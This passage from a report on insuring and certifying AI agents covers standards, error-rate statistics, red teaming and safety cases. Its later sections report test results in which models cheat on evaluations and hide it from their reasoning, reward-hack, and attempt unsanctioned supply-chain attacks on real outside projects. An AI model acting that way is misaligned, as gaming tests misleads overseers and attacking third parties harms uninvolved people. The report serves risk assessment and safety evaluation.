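| STAR for AI | Has no dedicated control; control AIS-09 covers invalid outputs generally | Yes | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Requires safeguards, outside tests at least every three months and a plan for costly errors | Yes | Quarterly |

ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, mostly requires processes. According to Trout and colleagues, it requires reliability testing but sets no benchmark, so a company could hold a certificate for a well-documented system even if its agent was often wrong. The advantage of this generality is that the standard suits almost any AI system and does not need constant revision. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains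 that the companies issuing the certificates must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006.

The NIST framework gives more specific advice on false statements but requires nothing. STAR for AI has detailed technical controls but focuses on cybersecurity, and its output control does not prescribe a way to reduce hallucinations. A shop could use either to plan its tests but would still have to decide how many false answers to accept.

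AIUC-1 is the most specific of the four on this hazard. Its control D001 calls for measures such as fact-checking, citations and warnings about uncertain answers, and the auditor needs to see that they exist in the product. Prediction Guard (2026), which sells software for this purpose, quotes the required evidence as "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", a check that the source documents support an answer. Control D002 requires the company to appoint outside testers. Control E003 requires a plan for hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums, with a named person in charge and steps for freezing the system and notifying customers.

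Trout and colleagues also describe AIUC-1 as the only performance-based standard of the four, because companies must reach certain benchmarks to be certified. The requirements and controls that AIUC published in July 2026 do not include a maximum error rate. They require the company to define the tests and record the results and repairs, which is closer to a process requirement. AIUC may well apply pass marks when it runs the tests, but an underwriter needs to know what they are, because an agent that gets one answer in 100 wrong is a very different risk from one that gets one in ten wrong.

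### An AIUC-1 audit

To set the scope at the start of an audit, the company and its auditor define the product or agent, identify the people responsible and review the system's architecture, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor.

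AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor can therefore choose which of its products to submit for certification. A vendor might get an agent certified that only answers questions and then sell a version that can also issue refunds. The buyer should check that the audit covered the same tools, model version and data sources as the product on offer.

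Sigman describes four further steps. AIUC's staff collect the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and identify where they fall short of the standard. The staff then help the company change its practices, policies or technical safeguards to fill the gaps. After these changes, AIUC tests the live system for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful outputs. Sensiba says the tests include thousands of adversarial prompts.

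The accredited auditor then examines the controls and decides whether they conform to the standard. Sensiba says this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards and certification body BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

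Because AIUC helps the company make repairs before the main tests, the product may perform much better in those tests than it would have a month earlier. An underwriter should ask for the original list of gaps and any failed tests as well as the certificate. A long list isn't necessarily a bad sign if the company fixed the faults and retests confirmed the fixes. But a company that needed outsiders to find basic faults may struggle to keep its agent safe between audits.

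Sigman says most companies finish certification in four to eight weeks. Fin, which sells customer service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. According to Fin, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the certified company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer who sees a January certificate in November should ask for the latest quarterly results, since the agent may have performed worse in October.

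### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because they were worried about fires from electrical equipment, which was then a new technology. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. Trout and colleagues present UL as a model for AI.

The law did not require UL's approval, but retailers and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark, and insurers treated it as a sign that a product was insurable. As industry practice settled, electrical and building codes began to require that UL or another approved body certify some products. The National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit that insurers also formed, drafted the electrical codes, and public authorities then adopted and enforced them.

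One example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects a dangerous electrical arc. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it in late 1996, and the US National Electrical Code added a requirement for it in 1999. Government engineers estimated that such devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27 per cent, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The devices probably contributed, but safer wiring and appliances may have too, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

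UL's method is harder to apply to AI agents than to electrical appliances. UL can test a sample of toasters because all units of the same design should behave in much the same way. Two shops that buy the same refund agent can get different error rates because each uploads its own policy and grants its own permissions. The model developer may later change the underlying model for both shops.

The pace of change is also different. UL's interrupter took four years to go from investigation to code requirement, while Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. They accept that this makes the comparison imperfect, and conclude that standards for agents will need much faster updates. UL's experience therefore supports the claim that insurers can fund a useful standards body more strongly than the claim that the same procedures would work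 for AI.

### How a standard fails

A standard becomes box-ticking when a company can satisfy it with documents that have little to do with how the product behaves. Zeltser says documentation alone can satisfy some AIUC-1 requirements in the safety and society categories, and advises buyers to ask what testing was done for those requirements.

For example, a company might require human oversight of its AI agent by having an employee review every refund above $100. An auditor who only read the policy would be satisfied, but examining 500 reviews might show that the employee approved every refund within three seconds. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters look at how often reviewers override the system. An override rate of zero would not prove carelessness, because the agent might have been right every time, so the auditor could insert some plainly wrong refunds and see whether the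 employee rejects them.

Tests can also go out of date when a standard is revised slowly. An insurer may learn little about this year's prompt injection attacks from a test made up of last year's. Standard-setters can avoid frequent revision by requiring companies to follow "best practices", but then auditors have to decide what those are, and they may disagree.

One drawback of fast revision is that certificates issued before and after a change may not be directly comparable. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged two of its requirements into others. AIUC recommends that assurance records state which version of the criteria the assessor used. An underwriter comparing two applicants would need that information.

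Even a strict, current standard can test for faults that have little effect on losses. AIUC-1 requires outside tests for "out-of-scope" answers, such as political discussion by an agent that should not discuss politics. In an invented example, a shop's refund agent has an expected annual loss of $100,000, of which $80,000 comes from false promises, $15,000 from unauthorised payments and $5,000 from political remarks. Halving the false promises would save $40,000, compared with $5,000 for eliminating the political remarks. If both improvements cost the same, a company following a standard that gave them equal weight would waste money. The insurer would also misjudge the risk, because an agent that never discussed politics but often invented refund rules could score as well as one with the opposite fault.

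Trout and colleagues say that AIUC-1 and STAR for AI draw on libraries of real-world losses and safeguards from sources such as MITRE and OWASP, two organisations that catalogue security threats. Such libraries can show what goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how much each failure costs an insurer. A better test would compare claims from companies that met a requirement with claims from similar companies that did not, and requirements that made no difference would be dropped. Collecting enough claims could take several years. If it took three, AIUC could revise its standard 12 times in the meantime on its quarterly schedule.

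## Measuring how often a system fails

Insurers normally estimate how often a product will cause losses by counting the losses that similar products caused in earlier years. For AI products, they have few losses to count. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper on US liability, drew on a public database of 137 AI-related lawsuits going back to 2004. Most of the cases were unresolved, so Munich Re could not say what damages to expect. In 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* described the number of confirmed AI losses as still limited, though Allianz suspects that AI plays a part in many losses where nobody can prove it.

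A longer claims record would help less with AI than with house fires, because AI products keep changing. A claim settled in 2026 may concern a 2024 conversation with a model the vendor has since replaced. Trout and colleagues cite an AIUC analysis in which incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80 per cent in two years. An insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025 usage would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. The data are, according to the report, too noisy for firm conclusions, but they show how quickly a claims record could become misleading.

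Industry-wide claims data also hide differences between products, including those built on the same model. Trout and colleagues propose a *performance evaluation*, which tests how often a particular system fails under the conditions in which it will be used. The insurer can then use the measured failure rate in place of a rate from past claims.

### Benchmarks and performance evaluations

A *benchmark* gives many models the same questions so people can compare their scores. An underwriter can use one to spot a weak model or follow a trend, but not to price insurance for a particular product. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) points out that well-known benchmarks such as HELM and MMLU mainly assess the model by itself, not the finished product.

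A model that scores well on one task may do badly on another. Munich Re's 2024 paper *Insuring Generative AI* notes that GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a US graduate admissions exam but could not solve complex problems from programming contests. A shop could not tell from either result whether the model can apply the shop's refund policy.

A performance evaluation also differs from *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming can reveal how badly a system fails, but the share of attacks that succeed is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will get a wrong answer.

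### Running an evaluation

For example, the refund agent that the invented company sells to shops handles 2 million conversations a year. All figures for the agent are invented.

The company and its insurer first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Here a *costly error* is a conversation in which the agent promises or pays a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. If the agent says a refund takes five days when it takes seven, it has misstated the policy, but the mistake is unlikely to cause a claim. The definition should match what the insurance covers, so if the insurance also covers wrongly refused refunds, those refusals should count too.

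Next, the testers need conversations in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose 90 per cent of customers ask routine questions, on which the agent makes a costly error 0.02 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent ask about awkward cases, such as gifts bought with a voucher, on which the error rate is 0.32 per cent. The overall rate is then 0.05 per cent. If the testers split their questions evenly between the two groups, they would measure 0.17 per cent, more than three times the true rate. They can still test extra awkward cases, as long as they weight each group by its share of real use when they calculate the overall rate.

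The testers should then run the complete product, with its current instructions, the shop's documents, the refund tool and any human approvals. They can use a copy of the shop's payment system so that no money moves. If they tested only the underlying model, they would miss the error caused by last year's refund policy and any error that staff would have stopped.

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so testers often use another language model to grade them. When errors are this rare, a few false alarms can distort the result. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, 6,000 conversations would contain about three real errors, but a grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 would add about six false ones. People should therefore check every conversation the grader flags.

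Missed errors are harder to find. If people reread a random 500 of the conversations that the grader passed, they would probably find no errors, even if it had missed several. Testers can instead plant known errors and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 150 out of 200, it misses a quarter, so three confirmed errors would suggest about four real ones, and the estimated rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.067 per cent. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the grader misses more than a quarter of the natural ones.

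### What three errors in 6,000 tests mean

Suppose the agent makes three costly errors in 6,000 representative tests and the graders miss none. The measured rate is 0.05 per cent, which would mean 1,000 costly errors a year. But because the count is so small, another 6,000 tests could easily have produced one error or five.

The company should therefore report the rate with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.146 per cent, or about 206 to 2,920 errors a year. These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the highest and lowest true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were 0.146 per cent, 6,000 tests would produce almost nine errors on average, with only a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer. At the lower end, they would produce about 0.6 errors on average, with only a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more.

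The 95 per cent figure means that if the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. It is not the probability that the true rate lies between those particular limits.

A common shortcut, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), assumes that the measured rate varies around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve. For the refund agent, it gives an interval from minus 0.007 to 0.107 per cent. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low by almost 800 errors a year. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The refund agent's test is much larger, but the shortcut is still inaccurate because the test produced only three errors.

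More tests narrow the interval. Thirty errors in 60,000 tests would give the same 0.05 per cent rate, but with a range of about 670 to 1,430 errors a year. This tenfold increase in testing would halve the upper end of the range. If a failure is much rarer than these errors, even 60,000 ordinary tests might not produce one.

### From an error to a paid claim

Most errors may never become claims that the insurer has to pay. If the agent falsely promises a customer money, staff may correct the error before the customer relies on it, the customer may never ask for the money, or the shop may pay it without seeking compensation. If the shop does seek compensation from the company that sold the agent, the loss may be smaller than the deductible or outside the policy.

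The share of costly errors that lead to paid claims matters as much as the error rate. If one in 100 does, 1,000 costly errors a year produce ten claims, and the interval of 206 to 2,920 errors gives a range of about two to 29 claims. If one in 20 does, the same 1,000 errors produce 50 claims, with a range of about ten to 146. The test doesn't measure this share. Shops' complaint records would help the insurer estimate it, including complaints about refund promises that human staff made before the shop bought the agent.

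The insurer also needs an accurate count of conversations, since the same agent would make twice as many errors in 4 million conversations a year as in 2 million. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring usage directly, such as by counting requests to the model, because a company's revenue is only a crude guide to how much it uses AI. The refund agent's premium will depend on these numbers and on the cost of each claim.

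### What can make the estimate wrong

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the 6,000 tests are independent. Suppose the testers wrote many versions of the same questions, and all three errors came from rewordings of one question about gift cards. The three errors would then reflect a single fault, and how often it causes trouble would depend on how many customers ask about gift cards.

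Repeating a question causes a similar problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a repeat can produce a different answer, but testers still learn less from it than from a new question. Statisticians correct for this with a *clustered* standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty that treats related tests as a group. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing evaluations, cites work by Miller showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators typically report. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests, so if the standard error is three times as large, 6,000 related tests give about as much precision as 670 independent ones.

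Customers may also behave differently from testers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask set questions from their own accounts. The answers differed meaningfully from those the models gave outside any account, because the products adapt to each user. A refund agent that remembers a customer's past orders could likewise answer customers differently from testers with blank accounts. Customers' questions also change with the seasons. A test based on conversations from June might contain few questions about unwanted gifts, which could be common in January.

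An automated grader can make systematic errors as well as random ones. If the grader runs on the same model as the agent, both may misread the same clause of the refund policy, and the grader will then approve the resulting errors. Planted errors will reveal this only if some of them involve that clause, so people should also grade a sample of the hardest cases.

The agent may do well on a test because the questions were in the model's training data, or because the company kept repairing the agent and rerunning the same questions. A low error rate then doesn't show that the agent will handle new questions. The remedy is to also test it on recent conversations that nobody has used for training or repairs. If the agent does much worse on these than on the old test, the insurer should ignore the old result.

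Finally, the company may change the product after the test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which additions to an application's prompt improved some behaviours and worsened others. An instruction that made a refund agent friendlier might also make it more generous with refunds.

The same paper recommends rerunning the tests before any prompt change, then giving the new version only 5 to 10 per cent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. This is a sensible way to catch obvious breakdowns, but it would rarely catch a rise in costly errors. Over 48 hours, 10 per cent of the refund agent's traffic is about 1,100 conversations, which would contain on average about half an error at the old rate and about one at double that rate. If the true rate had doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, even a full rerun of 6,000 tests would produce three errors or fewer, no more than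 expected at the old rate, about 15 per cent of the time.

### Whether test rates predict failures in use

Some of the best public evidence comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers compared these rates with those in real conversations after the newer model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

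The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in use. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but it leaves an insurer with a wide range. If the estimate of 1,000 errors for the refund agent could be off by a factor of five either way, the true number could be between 200 and 5,000. The upper end is well above the 2,920 in the confidence interval.

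Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would score well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers found that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. However, it beat that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5.

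The simulation also did better than tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Across the releases, it got the direction right for 92 per cent of the larger changes that both methods could predict, compared with 54 per cent for those tests. An insurer should therefore start with the previous version's record in use, if there is one, and use representative tests to look for changes.

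The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This strongly supports testing the complete product, particularly when it uses tools.

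Insurers have several reasons to be cautious about these results. OpenAI's researchers were testing OpenAI's own models. They used the same graders before and after release, so if the graders missed half of the misbehaviour both times, the forecast could still have closely matched the measured rate, even though that rate was half the true one. The researchers also left out ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, and both are closer to what an insurer would cover. The graders counted misbehaviour whether or not it cost anyone money.

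### How Munich Re uses test results

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-step assessment. The insurer first examines how the developer builds, updates and monitors the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. The premium depends on the model's quality and on how stable its performance is.

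An average would not show whether the error rate is stable. A 2023 presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society lists variation over time and between subsets of the data among the things to review. If the refund agent's 0.05 per cent error rate were an average of 0.01 per cent at most shops and 0.5 per cent at a few, the insurer would want to know which kind of shop was likely to buy the agent next.

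Generative AI is harder to assess because a question may have many acceptable answers. Munich Re therefore ties each evaluation to one specified task and expects the developer to limit the topics and format of the questions. The insurer and the developer design the evaluation together and define what counts as a false or harmful answer. The tests should cover every kind of input or at least a representative sample. The insurer pays if damage occurs and the model has fallen below the agreed level of performance.

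This is close to the procedure for the refund agent, except that the guarantee adds a threshold. The white paper gives the example of a fraud detector guaranteed to catch at least 99 per cent of fraudulent transactions. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette about similar guarantees, including one that a property valuation will fall within 10 per cent of the sale price. The policy states the threshold, and the parties check whether the model met it by comparing its predictions with what happened.

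With this kind of threshold, the insurer covers errors above the expected number. Munich Re's FAQ also gives an example in which the vendor guarantees that its model will catch *every* fraudulent transaction. Any miss could then lead to a payment, so the premium would have to cover the expected misses too.

Suppose the refund agent's maker guarantees an error rate below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 2,000 costly errors a year. If the true rate is 0.05 per cent and errors are independent, the yearly total will almost always fall between about 940 and 1,060, far below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.12 per cent, which the test cannot rule out, the agent will break the guarantee practically every year. With this many conversations, nearly all of the insurer's risk comes from not knowing the true rate, rather than from chance variation in the number of errors.

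Regular reporting can reduce that risk. The agent handles 6,000 conversations in a little over a day, so the insurer would learn more from a few weeks of carefully graded use than from the original test. Leung and colleagues observe that Munich Re's product combines ongoing reporting with premiums that rise with usage and a limit on each guarantee, so the insurer can notice a cluster of failures early.

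Munich Re also plans for changes to the underlying model, which the company selling the product does not control. If the model's performance drops significantly, Munich Re may pause the cover or change the guaranteed threshold or the price. These options keep the insurer's risk closer to what it agreed to, but the customer could lose protection just as the product becomes less reliable.

Researchers at Munich Re have helped develop some of the statistics. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, estimate the probability that the true value will fall within a chosen range around a model's prediction, such as 10 per cent either side of a house's predicted price. They use *conformal prediction*, which compares past predictions with known outcomes and uses the size of the errors to estimate how far off new predictions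 may be. The basic method assumes that new cases resemble old ones, so they also tested it on data where the inputs had shifted. The method suits models that predict numbers, so someone would have to grade a refund agent's written answers before applying it.

### The missing link to insurance claims

No published study links AI test scores to insurance claims. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (2026) that he has seen no public demonstration of every step from a test result to the frequency and size of losses and then to a price. He also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

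Gallagher Re's judgment is fair for benchmarks but too harsh for a well-designed performance evaluation. An insurer with no claims data would prefer an agent with three costly errors in 6,000 tests to one with 60. But the insurer cannot yet know whether the second agent would produce 20 times as many claims, or only twice as many because shops watch it more closely.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas, 2021) models how a developer's choice of decision threshold affects its liability. A medical system that flags only the clearest tumours raises few false alarms but misses more cancers, and a missed cancer may lead to a much larger claim than a false alarm. The model shows why two equally accurate systems can warrant different premiums, but the paper does not test this against insurance claims.

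An insurer could test directly whether policyholders with higher measured error rates later have more claims per conversation, but it would need a lot of policyholders. Suppose it covers 50 companies whose agents tested well and 50 whose agents tested badly, and in a year the first group has five claims and the second has ten. Even if test results were unrelated to claims, the second group would have at least ten of the 15 claims about 15 per cent of the time. The insurer would need several more years of claims to be confident of the difference, and by then the companies would probably have replaced the agents it tested.

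## Testing for rare and severe failures

The refund agent made three costly errors in 6,000 tests, which gave its insurer a rough idea of how often ordinary mistakes happen. The insurer must also consider a severe data leak, in which the agent sends thousands of customers' records to a stranger. If such a leak would happen only once in several decades, 6,000 tests will almost certainly produce none, and the insurer has to decide how much that result should reassure it.

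### The rule of three

When n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through all n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. (The two-sided intervals used for the agent's ordinary errors leave only 2.5 per cent at each end, which would give about 3.7/n.)

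For 6,000 clean tests the upper bound is 0.05 per cent, or 1,000 severe leaks a year in 2 million conversations. The tests alone cannot rule out that many, though nobody would expect it. If each leak cost the insurer $5 million (another invented figure), the expected loss could be up to $5 billion a year. If a leak happened once in 100 years, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year.

To show that leaks happen less than once in 100 years, the company would have to show a rate below one in 200 million conversations. That would take about 600 million test conversations without a leak, which would cost $60 million at 10 cents each. If a grader wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000, people would have to check 600,000 of them. The company would also have to repeat the tests after any update that might affect leaks.

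The same arithmetic applies to experience in use. After one year without a leak, the agent could still have a true rate of three leaks a year, and showing that it leaks less than once in 100 years would take 300 years without a leak. The insurer therefore needs other kinds of evidence, such as how bad a leak could get and what would have to go wrong first.

### Red teaming and the size of a loss

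Persistent red-teamers might get the refund agent to reveal one other customer's address, or to hand over the shop's whole customer list. An insurer would want a much lower limit in the second case, even if both attacks took the same effort.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Under those conditions, the worst case for an insurer is the loss of a whole network to an attacker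 who spends very little, but the test doesn't measure how often anyone will try.

The share of attacks that succeed is harder to use, because an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding also depends on how many times they try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injection attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker would now need about 330 for an even chance of success, up from about 18, but software can make 330 attempts in an afternoon. For some other attacks, OpenAI reports a more useful measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a stated budget. An insurer could ask for this measure at several budgets and estimate how many people would put that much effort into attacking a shop.

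OpenAI also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and an underwriter should take the warning literally.

### Breaking parts of the system on purpose

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to conduct or require red teaming and, where applicable, *chaos testing*, or fault injection. In chaos testing, testers break one part of a copy of the system and watch how far the damage spreads.

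Testers of the refund agent might replace the current refund policy with last year's, make the approval software stop responding, or add another customer's record to the results of a customer search. The agent should then stop or call a person, but a badly built one might pay refunds without approval because it received no refusal.

The most useful measurement is how long the fault lasts before someone contains it. The agent handles about 5,500 conversations a day, so a fault that affected all of them would reach about 1,370 if staff took six hours to notice and about 57 if they took 15 minutes. The insurer can multiply these counts by the cost of each affected conversation to estimate the size of a loss. It needs another source, such as the company's incident log, for the frequency of such faults. If many policyholders share a model, a fault in it could spread much further than a test at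 one company would show.

### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Researchers have also tried to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. A language model's answers involve randomness, so a question that produced a safe answer may still have had a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates this chance for each question in a test, then uses the highest values to extrapolate how the highest chance will rise as users ask more questions.

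Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions to the refund agent has a one in a billion chance of causing a leak, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from nine to six. In the pattern Jones and colleagues found, each tenfold increase in questions cuts the number of zeros by roughly the same proportion. The riskiest of 10,000 questions would then have a one in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of a million would have about a one in 60 chance, so a company that had seen no leaks would still have good reason to expect one.

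The forecasts worked when the number of questions increased by up to a thousandfold. Starting from 6,000 tests, an increase of that size would cover 6 million conversations, or three years of the refund agent's traffic. A claim about 100 years would require extrapolating more than 30 times further. The method also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones, so it cannot forecast failures from a new kind of attack. It is hardest to apply to agents, because the chance of a long series of actions is much more difficult to estimate than that of a single answer.

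In 2026, researchers who simulated the release of new ChatGPT models instead used a sample of about 1.3 million conversations. Even if a sample of that size contained no leaks, the rule of three would still allow up to 4.6 leaks a year at the refund agent's volume. For failures this rare, both approaches are better at giving early warning than at showing that a product is safe.

### Making the failure impossible

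A company can avoid much of this difficulty by building the product so that a particular loss cannot happen. If the payment software rejects any refund above $100, no answer from the model can cause a $10,000 refund. The insurer then needs to check that the limit works, which is easier than testing the model's behaviour.

Limits have to match the loss the insurer is worried about. A cap of $100 per refund still allows 10,000 refunds totaling $1 million, so the insurer should also ask for a cap on the daily total. To limit leaks, the database could give the agent only the record of the customer it is talking to. Instructing the agent not to look at other records would be far weaker, because the model might not follow the instruction.

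A design limit can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the agent can leak data only in conversations where a customer uploads a document, and these make up one conversation in 1,000. The company could then support the once-in-100-years claim with 600,000 clean tests of such conversations instead of 600 million tests across all kinds of conversation. That is still a lot, and the calculation is wrong if the agent can leak data in any other way.

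Routes around such limits are easy to miss. AISI built its hardened network with a specialist security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security reports that a mistake in the router's settings nevertheless let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. An auditor should therefore attack the limit directly as well as through the agent, and repeat the attack whenever the settings change.

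### Safety cases

A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence. AISI uses the term for a structured argument that a system is safe in one setting, whether training or use. The company states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that a severe leak will happen less than once in 100 years. The company could support it with two smaller claims:

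- The restriction on database access will fail at most once in 10 years.
- When it does fail, a separate filter on outgoing messages will miss at most one leak in 10.

If the two protections are independent, a severe leak will happen at most once in 100 years. The company can support the second claim by planting 30 leaks and showing that the filter blocks them all, since 3/30 is one in 10. Thirty tests can partly substitute for 600 million because they start after the first protection has already failed.

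The first claim is much harder to support. By the rule of three, it would take 30 years without a failure, and a young company does not have that record. The company could use records from other users of the same database software, but those users may have set it up differently. It is also doubtful that the two protections fail independently. If half of the updates that broke the access restriction also switched off the filter, leaks would happen about once every 18 years. An underwriter should look for anything the two protections share, such as a server, a password or an engineer who can change both.

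Some safety cases argue instead that a system is unable to cause the harm. AISI has published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. This kind of argument works well for a weak model and needs no estimate of how often the model would misbehave. It could not work for GPT-6 Astra now. A developer that relied on it for an earlier model would need to replace it with an argument about safeguards, which takes more evidence.

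### What METR measured in GPT-5.6 Sol

Two evaluations from 2026 show how much an underwriter can learn from leading test organisations. The first is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

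GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
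| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent (50 out of 80) if the testers exclude the attempts that involved cheating. METR's estimates differ by much more because cheating was common on the long tasks that most affect the estimate, and excluding those attempts left no data for several of those tasks.

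METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it believes the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models. It also notes that OpenAI had to review and approve the post, and says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

An insurer could not price a policy from any of these numbers, even if the scoring were perfect. A time horizon measures capability, and a product that failed half the time would be unusable for most businesses. The cheating is more relevant, because an agent that breaks the rules of a coding test may also break a shop's rules when that is the easiest way to finish a task. A refund agent might close complaints quickly by approving refunds the shop forbids, and a test that scored only closed complaints would count each one as a success. METR says it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6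 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, but it gives no rate. An underwriter would want that rate and a scoring rule that the parties had agreed on before the test.

AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. Asking the models whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it, and the cheating was often not mentioned in their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Testers therefore have to watch what the model does.

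### AISI's simulated attacks

The second evaluation concerns behaviour that could cause a very large claim. In July 2026, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cyber filters switched off. During these tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. The intended victims were real people with no connection to the test.

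*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built to measure how often OpenAI's models would carry out such attacks. The researchers gave each model a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, a record of failed attempts and what looked like an accidental internet connection. Nobody asked the model to attack anything else. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, using other language models to simulate the outside world so that no action could reach a real system.

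GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver harmful code to an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, was zero. Five runs of the same scenario are closely related, but even if each model's runs amounted to only 100 independent tests, the gap between Astra and Sol would be far too large to attribute to chance.

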